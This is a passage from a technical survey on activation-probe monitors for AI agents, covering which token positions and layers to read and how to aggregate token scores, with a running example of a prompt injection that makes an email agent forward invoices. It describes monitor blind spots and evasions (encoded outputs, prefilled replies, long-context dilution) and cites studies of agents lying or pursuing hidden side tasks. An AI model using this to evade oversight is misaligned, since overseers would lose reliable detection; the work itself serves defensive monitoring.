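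Their monitor measures how far this average lies from the typical state for harmless prompts at each of several late layers. It then passes the distances to a small neural network. On held-out prompts for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the monitor's AUROC was 0.998. The best of four methods that read the generated text reached 0.90, and all four had to wait for the output. An attacker can evade some text methods by asking for the password in an encoded form, but the monitor reads the state before the model has encoded anything.

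Chauhan and Revankar attribute the high score partly to a controlled setup where they knew the credentials' locations. In a separate test on a mixture of benchmarks, the monitor caught 88% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1.5%. They excluded credentials sent through tool-call arguments. They describe this as a severe blind spot because many agents use credentials mainly in such calls. The results therefore don't show how well the monitor would detect an agent about to put a password into an email through a tool call.

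#### A weak result at the same position

Probes that read the last prompt token can still perform poorly. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) read this token before each tool call in three models on four sets of AgentDojo tasks. They trained the probes to predict incorrect calls using only runs without attacks, then tested them on runs with and without attacks. The AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.73.

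The average entropy of the tool call's tokens, a much simpler score, did better than the probe in all 12 combinations of model and condition, with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.82. Entropy measures how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. After correction for the number of comparisons, the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under one type of attack. The average entropy is available only when the call is complete, while the probe gives its score before the call begins.

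The probes may have been weak for reasons other than token position. Bhandari and Lingthep read only the final layer, had just over 1,000 training examples across the three models, and included no attacks in training. They also labeled examples by correctness rather than harm. An incorrect call can be harmless, and failing to call a needed tool would also count as incorrect, although they left those cases out of the comparison with entropy.

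### Reasoning tokens

If the model reasons before acting, a monitor can score it many times between the prompt and the call. Each new state can reflect the reasoning so far, including the results of random token sampling. Later states therefore contain more information for a monitor to use. This is consistent with the measurements by Jia and colleagues, who found that a larger share of the outcome is already fixed at later positions.

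In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) measured how well a probe could use such states. They gave harmful requests to reasoning models whose safety training had partly worn off, and labelled each final reply as a refusal or a harmful answer. Because every request was harmful, a probe could not succeed by detecting harmful requests. They recorded the final layer's state at the last token of each sentence of reasoning, reduced it to 50 numbers and trained a linear probe on those numbers to predict the label.

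Chan and colleagues report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of refusals found. A perfect score is 100. With no reasoning, a probe for a model with 7 billion parameters scored about 50. The score rose roughly in a straight line as the probe read more of the reasoning, reaching 75 to 80 at the end. Guessing scored 27 in their main test on the same set of requests. They estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning for a reliable prediction, which would leave 160 of the 260 tokens in the email example.

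The amount of reasoning still to come also matters. Chan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of sentences read and sentences left. When the reply was 50 sentences away, probes given at most five sentences scored between 35 and 40, while those given 30 to 40 sentences scored between 50 and 60. A probe trained only on complete reasoning did even better on partial reasoning. They think this suggests that the reasoning often elaborates on a choice the model has already made.

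The hidden states also predicted the reply better than the text of the reasoning did. In the later version of their paper, Chan and colleagues report an average gain of 13 F1 points over the best alternative. They attribute most of it to cases where the reasoning contradicts the reply, such as when the model writes that a request is illegal and then fulfils it. But F1 depends on the choice of threshold. On a measure that covers all thresholds, the best text classifier beat the probe slightly for one of the other models (53.2 against 52.7) and clearly for another (61.1 against 54.2).

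Prediction can get worse early in the reasoning before it improves. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes at nine positions, from just before the reasoning to its end. The AUROC for predicting the coming tool call started high, dropped at around the 5% point of the reasoning, and then recovered to nearly 1. They suggest that the reasoning temporarily makes the model less certain.

The choice of tokens could also produce this dip. The token just before the reasoning is nearly always the same across examples, but 5% of the way through, one example may be at a verb and another in the middle of a name. Much of the difference between their states would come from the current word. The earlier state still exists, and later tokens can attend to it, so a fall in the probe's score does not show that the model has lost the information. A monitor can keep the score from before the reasoning and combine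 it with later ones. It can also read only the ends of sentences, where the tokens are more alike, as Chan and colleagues did.

Hidden states from before the reasoning may contain more information about the situation, and later ones more about the response. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that choose whether to intervene, trained a probe to identify which of five types of situation the model faced. The probe's accuracy was 51% before the reasoning began and 34% by the end, compared with 20% for guessing. The study concludes that the model represents the type of situation as soon as it has read the context and works out what to do during the reasoning, but cautions that the early result mostly reflects understanding of the input. A high score before the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the probe predicts an action, unless the researcher has compared similar situations with different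 outcomes.

### The first tokens of the reply

The model begins its reply after the reasoning, or straight after the prompt if there is no reasoning. The state at the fifth token of the reply can reflect how the model has started to respond. In the email example, 55 tokens remain at that point.

One reason to wait this long is that the last token before the reply can look harmless even when the reply will be harmful. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) considers attacks in which someone writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues from text that already complies. It proposes a probe that averages the states at the first few tokens the model generates, and originally reported that the probe stopped nearly all such attacks. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's experimental results unsupported,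 including the claim that monitors reading the prompt miss these attacks.

The remaining argument is theoretical. A monitor that checks a single layer, and flags only states that look unlike harmless ones there, will miss any attack whose state looks harmless at that layer. This is true almost by definition, and it does not show how easily an attacker could produce such a state. It also applies to reply tokens as much as to prompt tokens, as Mitra notes. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that reading the first reply tokens would work better.

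Chua and colleagues provide better evidence. They averaged the states over the first 32 tokens of the reply to find a direction that separates harmful replies from harmless ones. They then used this direction to examine the model's replies to the disguised requests it had answered. Replies to requests that used a character or a rewording resembled ordinary harmful replies. Replies to requests written as code could also be distinguished from harmless ones, but less clearly. The states therefore contained a recognisable sign of harm during the reply, even where that sign was weak at the end of the request.

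This comparison probably makes a monitor look better than it would be in use. Chua and colleagues measured each type of attack at the token where its signal was strongest, but someone running a monitor would not know in advance which token that was. They were studying how the model represents harm, and they also did not report a false positive rate for a monitor.

The replies were also ordinary text, and an average over 32 tokens may come too late for an agent. If the agent in the email example wrote nothing to the user, 32 tokens would cover most of the 40-token call, including the tool's name and probably the recipient. A shorter average would leave more time, but the first few tokens are often a stock phrase that gives little information about the action.

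### The tokens of the tool call

A tool call has at least two useful positions to read. By the end of the tool's name, the model has chosen what kind of action to take, and in the email example about 35 tokens of the call remain. By the end of the call, the model has also chosen the arguments, and a monitor can still block the call because the software has not yet run it.

The tool's name can be a poor guide to harm, because the agent would also call send_email to answer a colleague. This may be one reason the probes of Zhu and colleagues did worse at the function call. In 99% of the hijacked runs of Qwen3-14B, the next call named the attacker's tool, but the first action differed from the one expected in a normal run in only 14% of the hijacked runs. So in at least 84% of them, the attacker's tool was apparently the one the agent would have called anyway. This is plausible in a banking test,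 where both the user and the attacker may want to send money.

The other two models fit this explanation less well. By the same calculation, the overlap was at least 64% for Qwen2.5-14B and 44% for Llama-3-8B, but Llama had the lower AUROC at the function call. The explanation also holds only if the probe read the state before the model had written the arguments.

The hidden state at the end of a call can reflect every argument. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) read the state at the last token of each call to detect incorrect calls. They tested 18 models on 750 examples each, and for later analysis kept only models that made correct calls more than 80% of the time. For most of these models, AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. It was about 0.06 higher on average for models with 70 billion parameters than for those with about 8 billion.

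The mistakes included arguments of the right type with the wrong value, such as a valid but incorrect date, which software that checks only the format of a call would not catch. Yeats and colleagues also tested probes on types of error absent from their training data, and many still had an AUROC above 0.75. The probes had therefore learned something more general than one kind of mistake.

Yeats and colleagues compared their probes with perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it wrote. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones, below the probes in both groups. Bhandari and Lingthep used an equivalent score, and it beat their probes in every combination. Unlike Yeats and colleagues, they read the state before the call, when it could not reflect the arguments the model wrote next. The contrasting results fit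 the idea that detecting a wrong argument requires reading the state after the model has written it. But the two studies also used different tasks, layers and training data, and neither compared the two positions directly.

A correct tool call can still be harmful. If an agent sends invoices to the address an attacker gave it, the call has no formatting error and its arguments match the instruction the agent is following. A probe trained on mistakes might give this call a low score. To detect such calls, a researcher would have to train a probe on harmful and harmless calls that use the same tool.

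Simple software can also check a completed tool call, so reading the hidden state at that point is useful mainly when the arguments look ordinary and the danger depends on why the agent chose them.

### Choosing a position

None of these studies compared all the positions using the same runs and a commitment label. The closest evidence comes from Sinha, whose commitment probe did no better when it read the state one step later. However, Sinha's model did not reason at length or sample its tokens. For models that do both, the results of Jia and colleagues and of Chan and colleagues suggest that later states are worth reading.

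For the agent in the email example, a reasonable design would score exposure at the end of each tool result and commitment at the last token before the reply. If the model reasons before replying, the monitor would update the commitment score at the end of each sentence of its reasoning. A final check would read the completed tool call before the software runs it. The researcher should train and test a separate probe at each position, because a direction that works at one may not work at another.

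The scores below come from different models, tasks and labels, so they cannot be used to rank the positions.

| Position | What the state can newly reflect | Tokens left in the example | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's request | The request | More than 260 | 75% accuracy on harmful requests that use persuasion (Zhao and colleagues) | Cannot reflect anything planted in later material |
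| End of a tool result | The planted text | 260 | AUROC 0.993 for hijacked and aligned runs of Qwen3-14B (Zhu and colleagues) | May detect only exposure |
| Last token before the reply | The complete prompt | 260 | AUROC above 0.90 for whether the model will call a tool (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | Reasoning and sampling can still change the outcome |
| Halfway through the reasoning | Half of the reasoning | 160 | F1 for refusals rises from 50 before the reasoning to 75–80 at its end (Chan and colleagues) | Scores can vary with the current word |
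| Fifth token of the reply | How the reply begins | 55 | No supported figure; Mitra withdrew the results | May contain only a stock phrase |
| End of the tool's name | The choice of tool | 35 | AUROC 0.846 at the function call for Qwen3-14B (Zhu and colleagues) | Harmful and harmless calls can use the same tool |
| End of the tool call | All the arguments | 0 | AUROC mostly above 0.80 for incorrect calls (Yeats and colleagues) | Can block the call only if the software waits |

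## Which layer to read

Once the label and token position are settled, the choice of layer affects how well the probe can predict but hardly affects lead time. At 50 tokens a second, the model passes each token through all its layers in about 20 milliseconds, so a state from layer 30 is available almost as soon as one from layer 10.

### Why layers differ

Layers differ because each one can build on what earlier layers have computed. After one or two layers, the state at the word "forward" in the planted email probably reflects the word and its neighbours. It usually takes more layers to represent that the word belongs to an instruction, that the instruction is inside an email, and that the user never asked for it, because the model has to combine several pieces of information. The final state must also be usable for predicting the next token.

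Researchers often say that early layers hold wording, middle layers hold more abstract content, and late layers hold the next token. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trace part of this view to studies of BERT, an older language model, which found grammar in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, so those studies are weak evidence about the last layers of a model that predicts the next token.

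Newer results partly support this picture. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes at every layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to tell correct answers from made-up ones. The probes worked best at layers 12 to 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 to 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probe accuracy in an 80-layer model rose until layer 30 and then fell slowly.

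Probe performance falls only slightly after the middle layer, though. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.918 at the last. A small drop is expected because each layer only adds to the residual stream. A probe can often read the same property across many consecutive layers, as Bajwa and Poesio found for deception.

Some probes perform almost equally well at every layer. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe for lies in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer and lowest at the last. All the lies came from prompts with the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. When AUROC is close to 1 even in the first few layers, the researcher should check whether the two groups of prompts differ in wording.

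### How to run a layer sweep

For the email agent, a sweep would go as follows.

1. Group the runs by scenario. All versions of the invoice attack, including translations, rewordings and repeated samples, form one family. Divide the families, not the individual runs, into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the agent and save the hidden state at the chosen token after every layer, along with a label for what the agent did.
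3. Train one probe per layer on the training families, with the same labels and the same type of classifier each time. Set the penalty on large weights using the training families only.
4. Score every probe on the validation families, and plot the score against the layer.
5. Choose the best layer. If several neighbouring layers do about equally well, choose one near the middle of the group.
6. Fix the layer, the weights and the threshold, then test once on data that played no part in any earlier step, preferably from another source, such as a different benchmark.

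If runs from one family appear in both the training and validation sets, the layer with the highest validation score may be the one that best identifies the scenario. Testing on data from another source also helps catch shortcuts that all the original scenarios share, such as a common template.

Testing every layer takes little computing, because a single pass through the model produces the hidden states of all its layers. Lee and colleagues scored every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, far less time than it takes to collect enough harmful runs.

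### The sweep in *PRISM*

Bonás and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They gave an agent with tools harmful requests, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They labelled a response unsafe if it proposed a valid tool call that advanced the request, even if the accompanying text refused. Every request was harmful, so the probes could not predict the label just by detecting a harmful request.

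Bonás and colleagues trained the probes on 35 scenarios and compared the layers on 16 others, keeping related scenarios in the same set. Each of the 16 appeared in five languages, and they sampled 32 responses to each version, or 2,560 responses per model. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the input. They chose the layer with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe responses that the probe flags and the share of safe responses that it doesn't flag. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

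| Model | Number of layers | Chosen layer (counting from 0) | Unsafe responses among those with a label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 2 of 2,560 | 97% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 34 | 21 | 318 of 2,559 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 26 | 1,715 of 2,541 | 74% |

The highest score in this table is the least reliable, since Qwen gave only two unsafe responses, both from one family. The published accuracy figures imply that the probe at layer 18 caught both and flagged about 6% of the safe responses. Only false alarms separated the layers that caught both, and a third unsafe response from another family could have changed which layer was chosen.

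Bonás and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by drawing 11 families at random, with repeats allowed, from the 11 in the validation set. They did this 10,000 times and recalculated the score for each draw. For Qwen, 3,491 draws missed the only family with unsafe responses, so balanced accuracy was undefined for those draws.

The other two models produced many unsafe responses, but there is less independent evidence than the totals suggest, because all 32 responses to an input follow from the same hidden state at the last input token. Each layer's score is therefore based on 16 × 5 = 80 hidden states from 11 families. If an input gets both safe and unsafe responses, the probe will be wrong about some of them whatever it predicts, which may explain part of Llama's low score.

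A later check of the Llama labels raised the number of unsafe responses from 1,715 to 1,722, and layer 26 remained the best. This shows that the choice was robust to a few labelling mistakes, but not that it would hold for new scenarios. Bonás and colleagues caution that their intervals for individual layers don't account for picking the best of many. They also reserved the final test scenarios for steering experiments. The scores of 97%, 85% and 74% all come from the data used to select the layers, so they are probably somewhat too high.

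The layer chosen using the same validation scenarios was 40 of 64 for Qwen3.5-27B, 20 of 40 for Ministral-3-14B and 78 of 80 for Llama-3.1-70B. From the smaller to the larger model, the chosen depth fell from about 65% to 53% in Ministral and rose from 84% to 99% in Llama. A layer so close to the output could plausibly show the start of a tool call, but with 80 hidden states per layer, the shift could also be due to chance.

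### How large a gap between layers must be

Suppose a sweep uses 20 harmful and 200 harmless validation cases, and one layer has an AUROC of 0.85. A standard approximation for the standard error, with A for the AUROC, m for the number of harmful cases and n for the number of harmless ones, is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.739, Q₂ is 0.781 and A² is 0.7225, so

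SE² = (0.1275 + 19 × 0.0166 + 199 × 0.0586) / 4,000 = 0.0030

and the standard error is about 0.055. A 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.96.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 harmful cases. Increasing the harmless cases from 200 to 2,000 would reduce the standard error only from 0.055 to 0.054, while increasing the harmful cases to 80 instead would reduce it to 0.029. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, so the result would be even less certain if the 20 harmful runs came from three scenario families.

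Now suppose another layer scores 0.82. If the researcher had tested the two layers on separate sets of cases of this size, the standard error of the gap would be about √2 × 0.055 = 0.078, and a gap of 0.03 would mean nothing. But a sweep tests every layer on the same cases, and a case that is hard to classify at layer 17 is usually hard at layer 18 too. Much of the error is therefore common to both layers and cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the standard error of the gap is

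0.055 × √(2(1 − r))

This is 0.025 when r is 0.9, so the gap of 0.03 is still within the noise. When r is 0.99, it is 0.008, and the gap is clear.

A researcher can use a paired bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between two layers' AUROCs. They draw scenario families at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original set. They then calculate the difference in AUROC on that draw, and repeat the process several thousand times. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the sweep has not shown that one layer is better. Lee and colleagues used paired bootstrap tests on datasets of about 4,000 to 20,000 examples. The gap between the middle layer and a combination of the five best layers averaged 0.013, and it was significant in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With 20 harmful cases, a test would usually miss a gap that small.

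Picking the highest of many noisy scores also biases the result upward. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.85, each measured with a standard error of 0.055, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.9. The highest-scoring layer would then score about 0.89 on average. The extra 0.04 would be luck, and a sweep on new cases would probably pick a different layer. The separate test in step 6 removes this bias from the reported score, but it cannot identify which of several similar layers is truly best.

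### Layers chosen in other studies

Noise and ties help to explain why studies have chosen such different layers. Zhu and colleagues ran a cross-validated sweep over the layers of each of nine models. The chosen layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in Mistral-7B to layer 53 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, and both probes had an AUROC of 1.000. When a probe can reach a perfect score, many layers are likely to tie, so the choice among them means very little.

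The sweep's choice of early layers also fits the suspicion that some of these probes detected only exposure to an attack. Mistral resisted 2 of 576 attacks, and Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, for which the sweep chose layer 5, resisted none. GLM-4-9B is an exception, because it also followed every attack but its best layer was 23.

A poor score in a sweep can be due to the classifier rather than the layer. At layer 5 of Gemma-3-12B, the logistic probe had an AUROC of only 0.878, while the simpler detector, based on a single direction, scored 1.000. The state therefore contained the information needed to separate the groups.

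The penalty on large weights can matter more than the choice between reasonable layers. In instruction-tuned versions of their three models, Lee and colleagues raised the average AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957 by strengthening this penalty. That gain is twice the gap between the middle layer and the best one in the original models. A researcher who compares layers using a badly chosen penalty may be ranking them by how much the probes trained on them overfit.

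Other teams searched less. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to detect high-stakes conversations, and Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini. For two smaller models, McKenzie and colleagues tried only every fifth layer, which is reasonable because neighbouring layers tend to score similarly. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, reports preliminary trials at layers 20, 25 and 31 and uses layer 20 for its main analysis. Testing only three layers can rule out a very bad choice but isn't enough to find the best layer.

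### Reading several layers at once

A monitor can avoid depending on one layer by reading several. The simplest way is to train a separate probe at each layer and average their outputs. Lee and colleagues did this with a method called LayerMix, which ranks the layers by cross-validation on the training data and averages the probes from the best five. These are the average results over three models and three datasets:

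| Layers read | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.918 |
| Middle layer | 0.941 |
| All layers, outputs averaged | 0.944 |
| Best single layer, chosen with hindsight | 0.952 |
| Best five layers, outputs averaged | 0.954 |

The five chosen layers were usually adjacent, and using three or seven gave almost the same result. Averaging therefore gained only 0.002 over the best single layer. Its main advantage is that the designer does not have to identify that layer exactly. Averaging every layer did slightly worse than averaging the best five, presumably because the weaker layers dilute the average.

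These figures may not carry over to a model's own actions, because Lee and colleagues gave the models ready-made correct and incorrect answers to read. In a small pilot, they tested the direction separating the two on answers that Qwen2.5-7B had generated itself. The AUROC fell to 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

#### Joining layers into one vector

Another option is to join the states from all the layers into one long vector, as Cunningham and colleagues did. They tested their probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe that used all the layers missed about 1.4% of these attempts, and every version that used fewer layers missed more.

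Joining layers did much worse for Lee and colleagues, whose probe on three joined layers (one early, one middle and one late) had an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.952 for the best single layer. The amount of training data may explain the difference between the two studies. A probe on three joined states of 4,096 numbers each needs 12,288 weights, and one on all the layers of a 32-layer model would need 131,072, but Lee and colleagues' smallest dataset had only 4,135 examples. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic had a much larger collection of conversations and found that a quarter of it was enough. The studies also differ in their models, labels and training methods, so this explanation is untested. For an agent monitor with a few hundred harmful runs, averaging separate probes seems safer than joining layers.

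#### Choosing over the whole grid of tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro's probe learns which tokens and layers to use. It first combines the states of all the tokens in each layer into one summary vector. It then combines the summaries from all the layers, along with one from the vectors that enter the first layer, and passes the result to a linear classifier.

They tried three ways of combining vectors. Direct pooling takes the average or the maximum of each entry across the vectors. A scoring gate learns a list of weights w, gives each vector x a score s = tanh(w·x), and then averages the vectors with weights proportional to e^s. The third is self-attention, a smaller version of the operation the language model uses to bring in information from other tokens.

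They tested these probes on Llama-3.2-3B with ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labeled for toxicity and attempted jailbreaks. The last column below shows results on the same prompts for probes trained on a different dataset, WildGuardMix.

| Way of combining | Trainable weights | F1, trained on ToxicChat | F1, trained on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 3,000 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
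| Scoring gate | 100,000 | 80.5 | 64.8 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 |

The self-attention probe did slightly better than a separate toxicity classifier with 780 million parameters, which scored 82.2 after training on ToxicChat. The three methods ranked in the same order on two larger models. All three lost a lot of accuracy when the training data came from elsewhere, although self-attention lost the least.

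The scoring gate cannot single out one layer, although it was designed to. The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so one layer's summary can have at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers and therefore 29 summaries, so none can have more than 21% of the total weight. The gate therefore computes a broad average that mildly favors some layers. Self-attention does not have this limit, which may be one reason it did better.

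The comparison does not show how much the extra layers helped, because the stronger probes also have more weights and combine tokens more flexibly, and the main safety results include no single-layer probe that treats tokens the same way. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) isolates the effect of the layers better, since its probe applies attention to all the layers at one token. When Lee and colleagues trained that probe on their own data, its AUROC was 0.928, lower than that of a plain linear probe at the middle layer. They note that its designers built it for model-generated answers, so their test may have put it at a disadvantage.

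#### Several layers in an agent

The most relevant evidence for agents comes from *Telling FIBS*, which compares four probes that read six layers evenly spaced from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations to detect statements that the model believes are false. They then applied them to agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each tool call, they added a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probes' scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

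Two of the probes train a separate classifier on each of the six layers and average them, leaving out any that fitted their training data poorly. The other two combine the layers before classifying and also read many tokens. On most of the larger models, all four probes had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the two that combine layers and tokens scored 0.98, while the averaged linear probes scored 0.89. The averaged probes read only one token, so the difference could as easily come from reading more tokens as from how the layers are combined.

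All of these scores come after the tool call. None of the experiments on combining layers, including this one, tested whether combining them helps predict a harmful call before the model makes it.

### Choosing a layer without a sweep

A designer with only a few harmful runs can't learn much from a sweep over layers, and has to start from what has worked elsewhere. The middle of the model is a reasonable default. Lee and colleagues found that reading there gave an AUROC 0.011 lower than reading the best layer, while reading the last layer gave one 0.034 lower.

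A layer somewhat past the middle may be better for predicting what the model will do. Five of the six layers that Bonás and colleagues chose were between 53% and 84% of the way through the model, and Sinha's commitment probe used layer 20 of 28. This evidence is limited, but it suggests trying about layer 20 in a 32-layer model.

Reading several layers is safer than relying on one. Following the spacing in *Telling FIBS*, a monitor for a 32-layer model could average the outputs of separate probes trained at about layers 10, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 29. This takes about six times as much compute as one linear probe, but still a negligible amount compared with running the model itself.

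A layer number from a paper about another model is a poor guide to which layer to read, and even the relative depth may not carry over to a larger model from the same family. The layer may also need to change with the label being predicted.

The designer can postpone the final choice of layer by saving the states from every layer while collecting runs. For a 32-layer model of this size, saving one token position takes about 260 kilobytes per run (131,072 numbers at two bytes each). Once there are enough harmful runs, the designer can sweep the layers without running the agent again.

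## Combining readings from many tokens

A probe at one layer and one token position gives one score, but an agent session contains thousands of tokens, and a harmful step can come anywhere in it. The conversations that Alfano and colleagues used to test their monitor are up to 221,000 tokens long. In a session that long, the email agent might read its inbox dozens of times and forward the invoices only once. A monitor that read only the end of the user's request would miss the planted instruction because the agent would not have seen it yet, and one that read only the end of the session could not stop the email because it would already have been sent.

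A monitor that reads one fixed position in each step relies on a single noisy reading. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran probes on every token that reasoning models generated. When the probe read one token at a time, its output, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens. Many monitors therefore score every token and use an aggregation rule to combine the scores into one decision.

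### The main rules

Suppose an email session has 10,000 tokens, and a linear probe gives each token a raw score s(t) = w·h(t) + b, before the sigmoid. Scores above zero point to harm. The ten consecutive tokens that start the invoice-forwarding call score +5, and the other 9,990 tokens score −1. The common rules give very different results:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of s(t) / n | −0.99 |
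| Softmax weighting | average of s(t), with weights proportional to e^(s(t)/φ) | −0.98 if φ = 5; 0.73 if φ = 1 |
| Attention weighting | average of v·h(t), with weights proportional to e^(q·h(t)) | Depends on q and v |
| Maximum | highest s(t) | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over T consecutive tokens | 5 if T = 10; 0.5 if T = 40 |
| Exponential moving average | e(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·e(t−1), then take the highest e(t) | 4.99 if α = 0.5 |
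| Recurrent state | m(t) = (1 − z(t))·m(t−1) + z(t)·c(t), then apply a linear probe to m(t) | Depends on training |

The mean is (10 × 5 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.994. A session with no harmful tokens would have a mean of −1, so the harmful call changes the result by only 0.006.

Attention weighting uses one learned list of numbers, q, to set the weight of each token and another, v, to set its score. This lets the probe ignore most of the text, but the result is still an average over all of it. Suppose each harmful token gets r times the weight of a harmless one. In a session of n tokens, the average rises above zero only if

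r > (n − 10) / 50

r has to be about 4 for a 200-token prompt, about 200 for 10,000 tokens, and about 20,000 for a million. A probe trained on short prompts can fit its training data with a small r and then fail on long prompts.

The maximum doesn't have this problem, because extra harmless tokens cannot lower it. The maximum of rolling means has the same advantage if the window is about as long as the harmful passage. But a 40-token window around the ten harmful tokens also includes 30 harmless ones, which reduce its average to 0.5.

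In an exponential moving average, each new token replaces a fixed share α of the previous value. With α = 0.5, the value climbs to 4.99 during the harmful passage and falls below zero three tokens after it ends. A recurrent state m works similarly, but it is a list of numbers, and the share replaced, z(t), varies from token to token. In the simple version shown here, the probe computes both z(t) and the new content c(t) from the current token. Training can make z(t) small for routine text, so the state keeps a suspicious instruction for thousands of tokens, and large for a refusal, so the state then discards the instruction.

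Once a running maximum passes the threshold, it stays above it, even if the agent then does only harmless work. If the monitor has to judge each action separately, the designer has to reset the maximum at each step.

### Why a maximum raises more false alarms in long sessions

A maximum gives every extra token a chance to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has a chance ε of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

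1 − (1 − ε)^n

If each token has a one in 100,000 chance (ε) of raising a false alarm, and tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1% for 1,000 tokens, 17% for 19,000 tokens (about the median length of the conversations used by Alfano and colleagues), and more than 99.9% for 900,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens usually have related scores, so the real chance rises more slowly, but a threshold chosen on short texts will still be too low for long ones.

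Averaging scores over a short window allows a lower alarm threshold for the same false-alarm rate. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep false alarms to 1% of 10,000-token sessions, a monitor that uses the maximum single-token score needs a threshold of about 3.75. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a monitor that uses the maximum ten-token average needs a threshold of about 0.5. Ten harmful tokens averaging +2 would easily exceed the window threshold, but usually none of them would reach the single-token threshold. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring scores are correlated.

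Averaging over a window can hide a very short signal. If one token scores +5 and the other nine score −1, the average is −0.4. Hiding the high score is useful if it occurred by chance, but harmful if that token is the attacker's address.

### Short-prompt probes on very long prompts

In a January 2026 paper, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these rules on prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because loading the hidden states of prompts with up to a million tokens multiplied the resources needed for training by 22. They also set each probe's threshold on short prompts, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

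The long test prompts consisted of short coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

Most of the probes pass each hidden state through a small two-layer network before combining tokens. The attention probe then computes several weighted averages, called heads, and adds them up. Kramár and colleagues introduced two alternatives. MultiMax replaces each head's average with that head's highest single-token score. The other combines attention with the maximum of rolling means by taking the highest attention-weighted average from any ten-token window.

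| Rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average of linear scores | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax in training and in use | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
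| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones. Replacing the attention probe's averages with maxima after training let it catch every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of those harmless prompts, but MultiMax results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

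The maximum of rolling attention averages did well on both kinds of long prompt without any long training examples, coming close to the attention probe that had trained on long prompts. An automated search over about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an ordinary attention probe, also arrived at designs that take a maximum. The best of these had results statistically indistinguishable from those of the rolling design.

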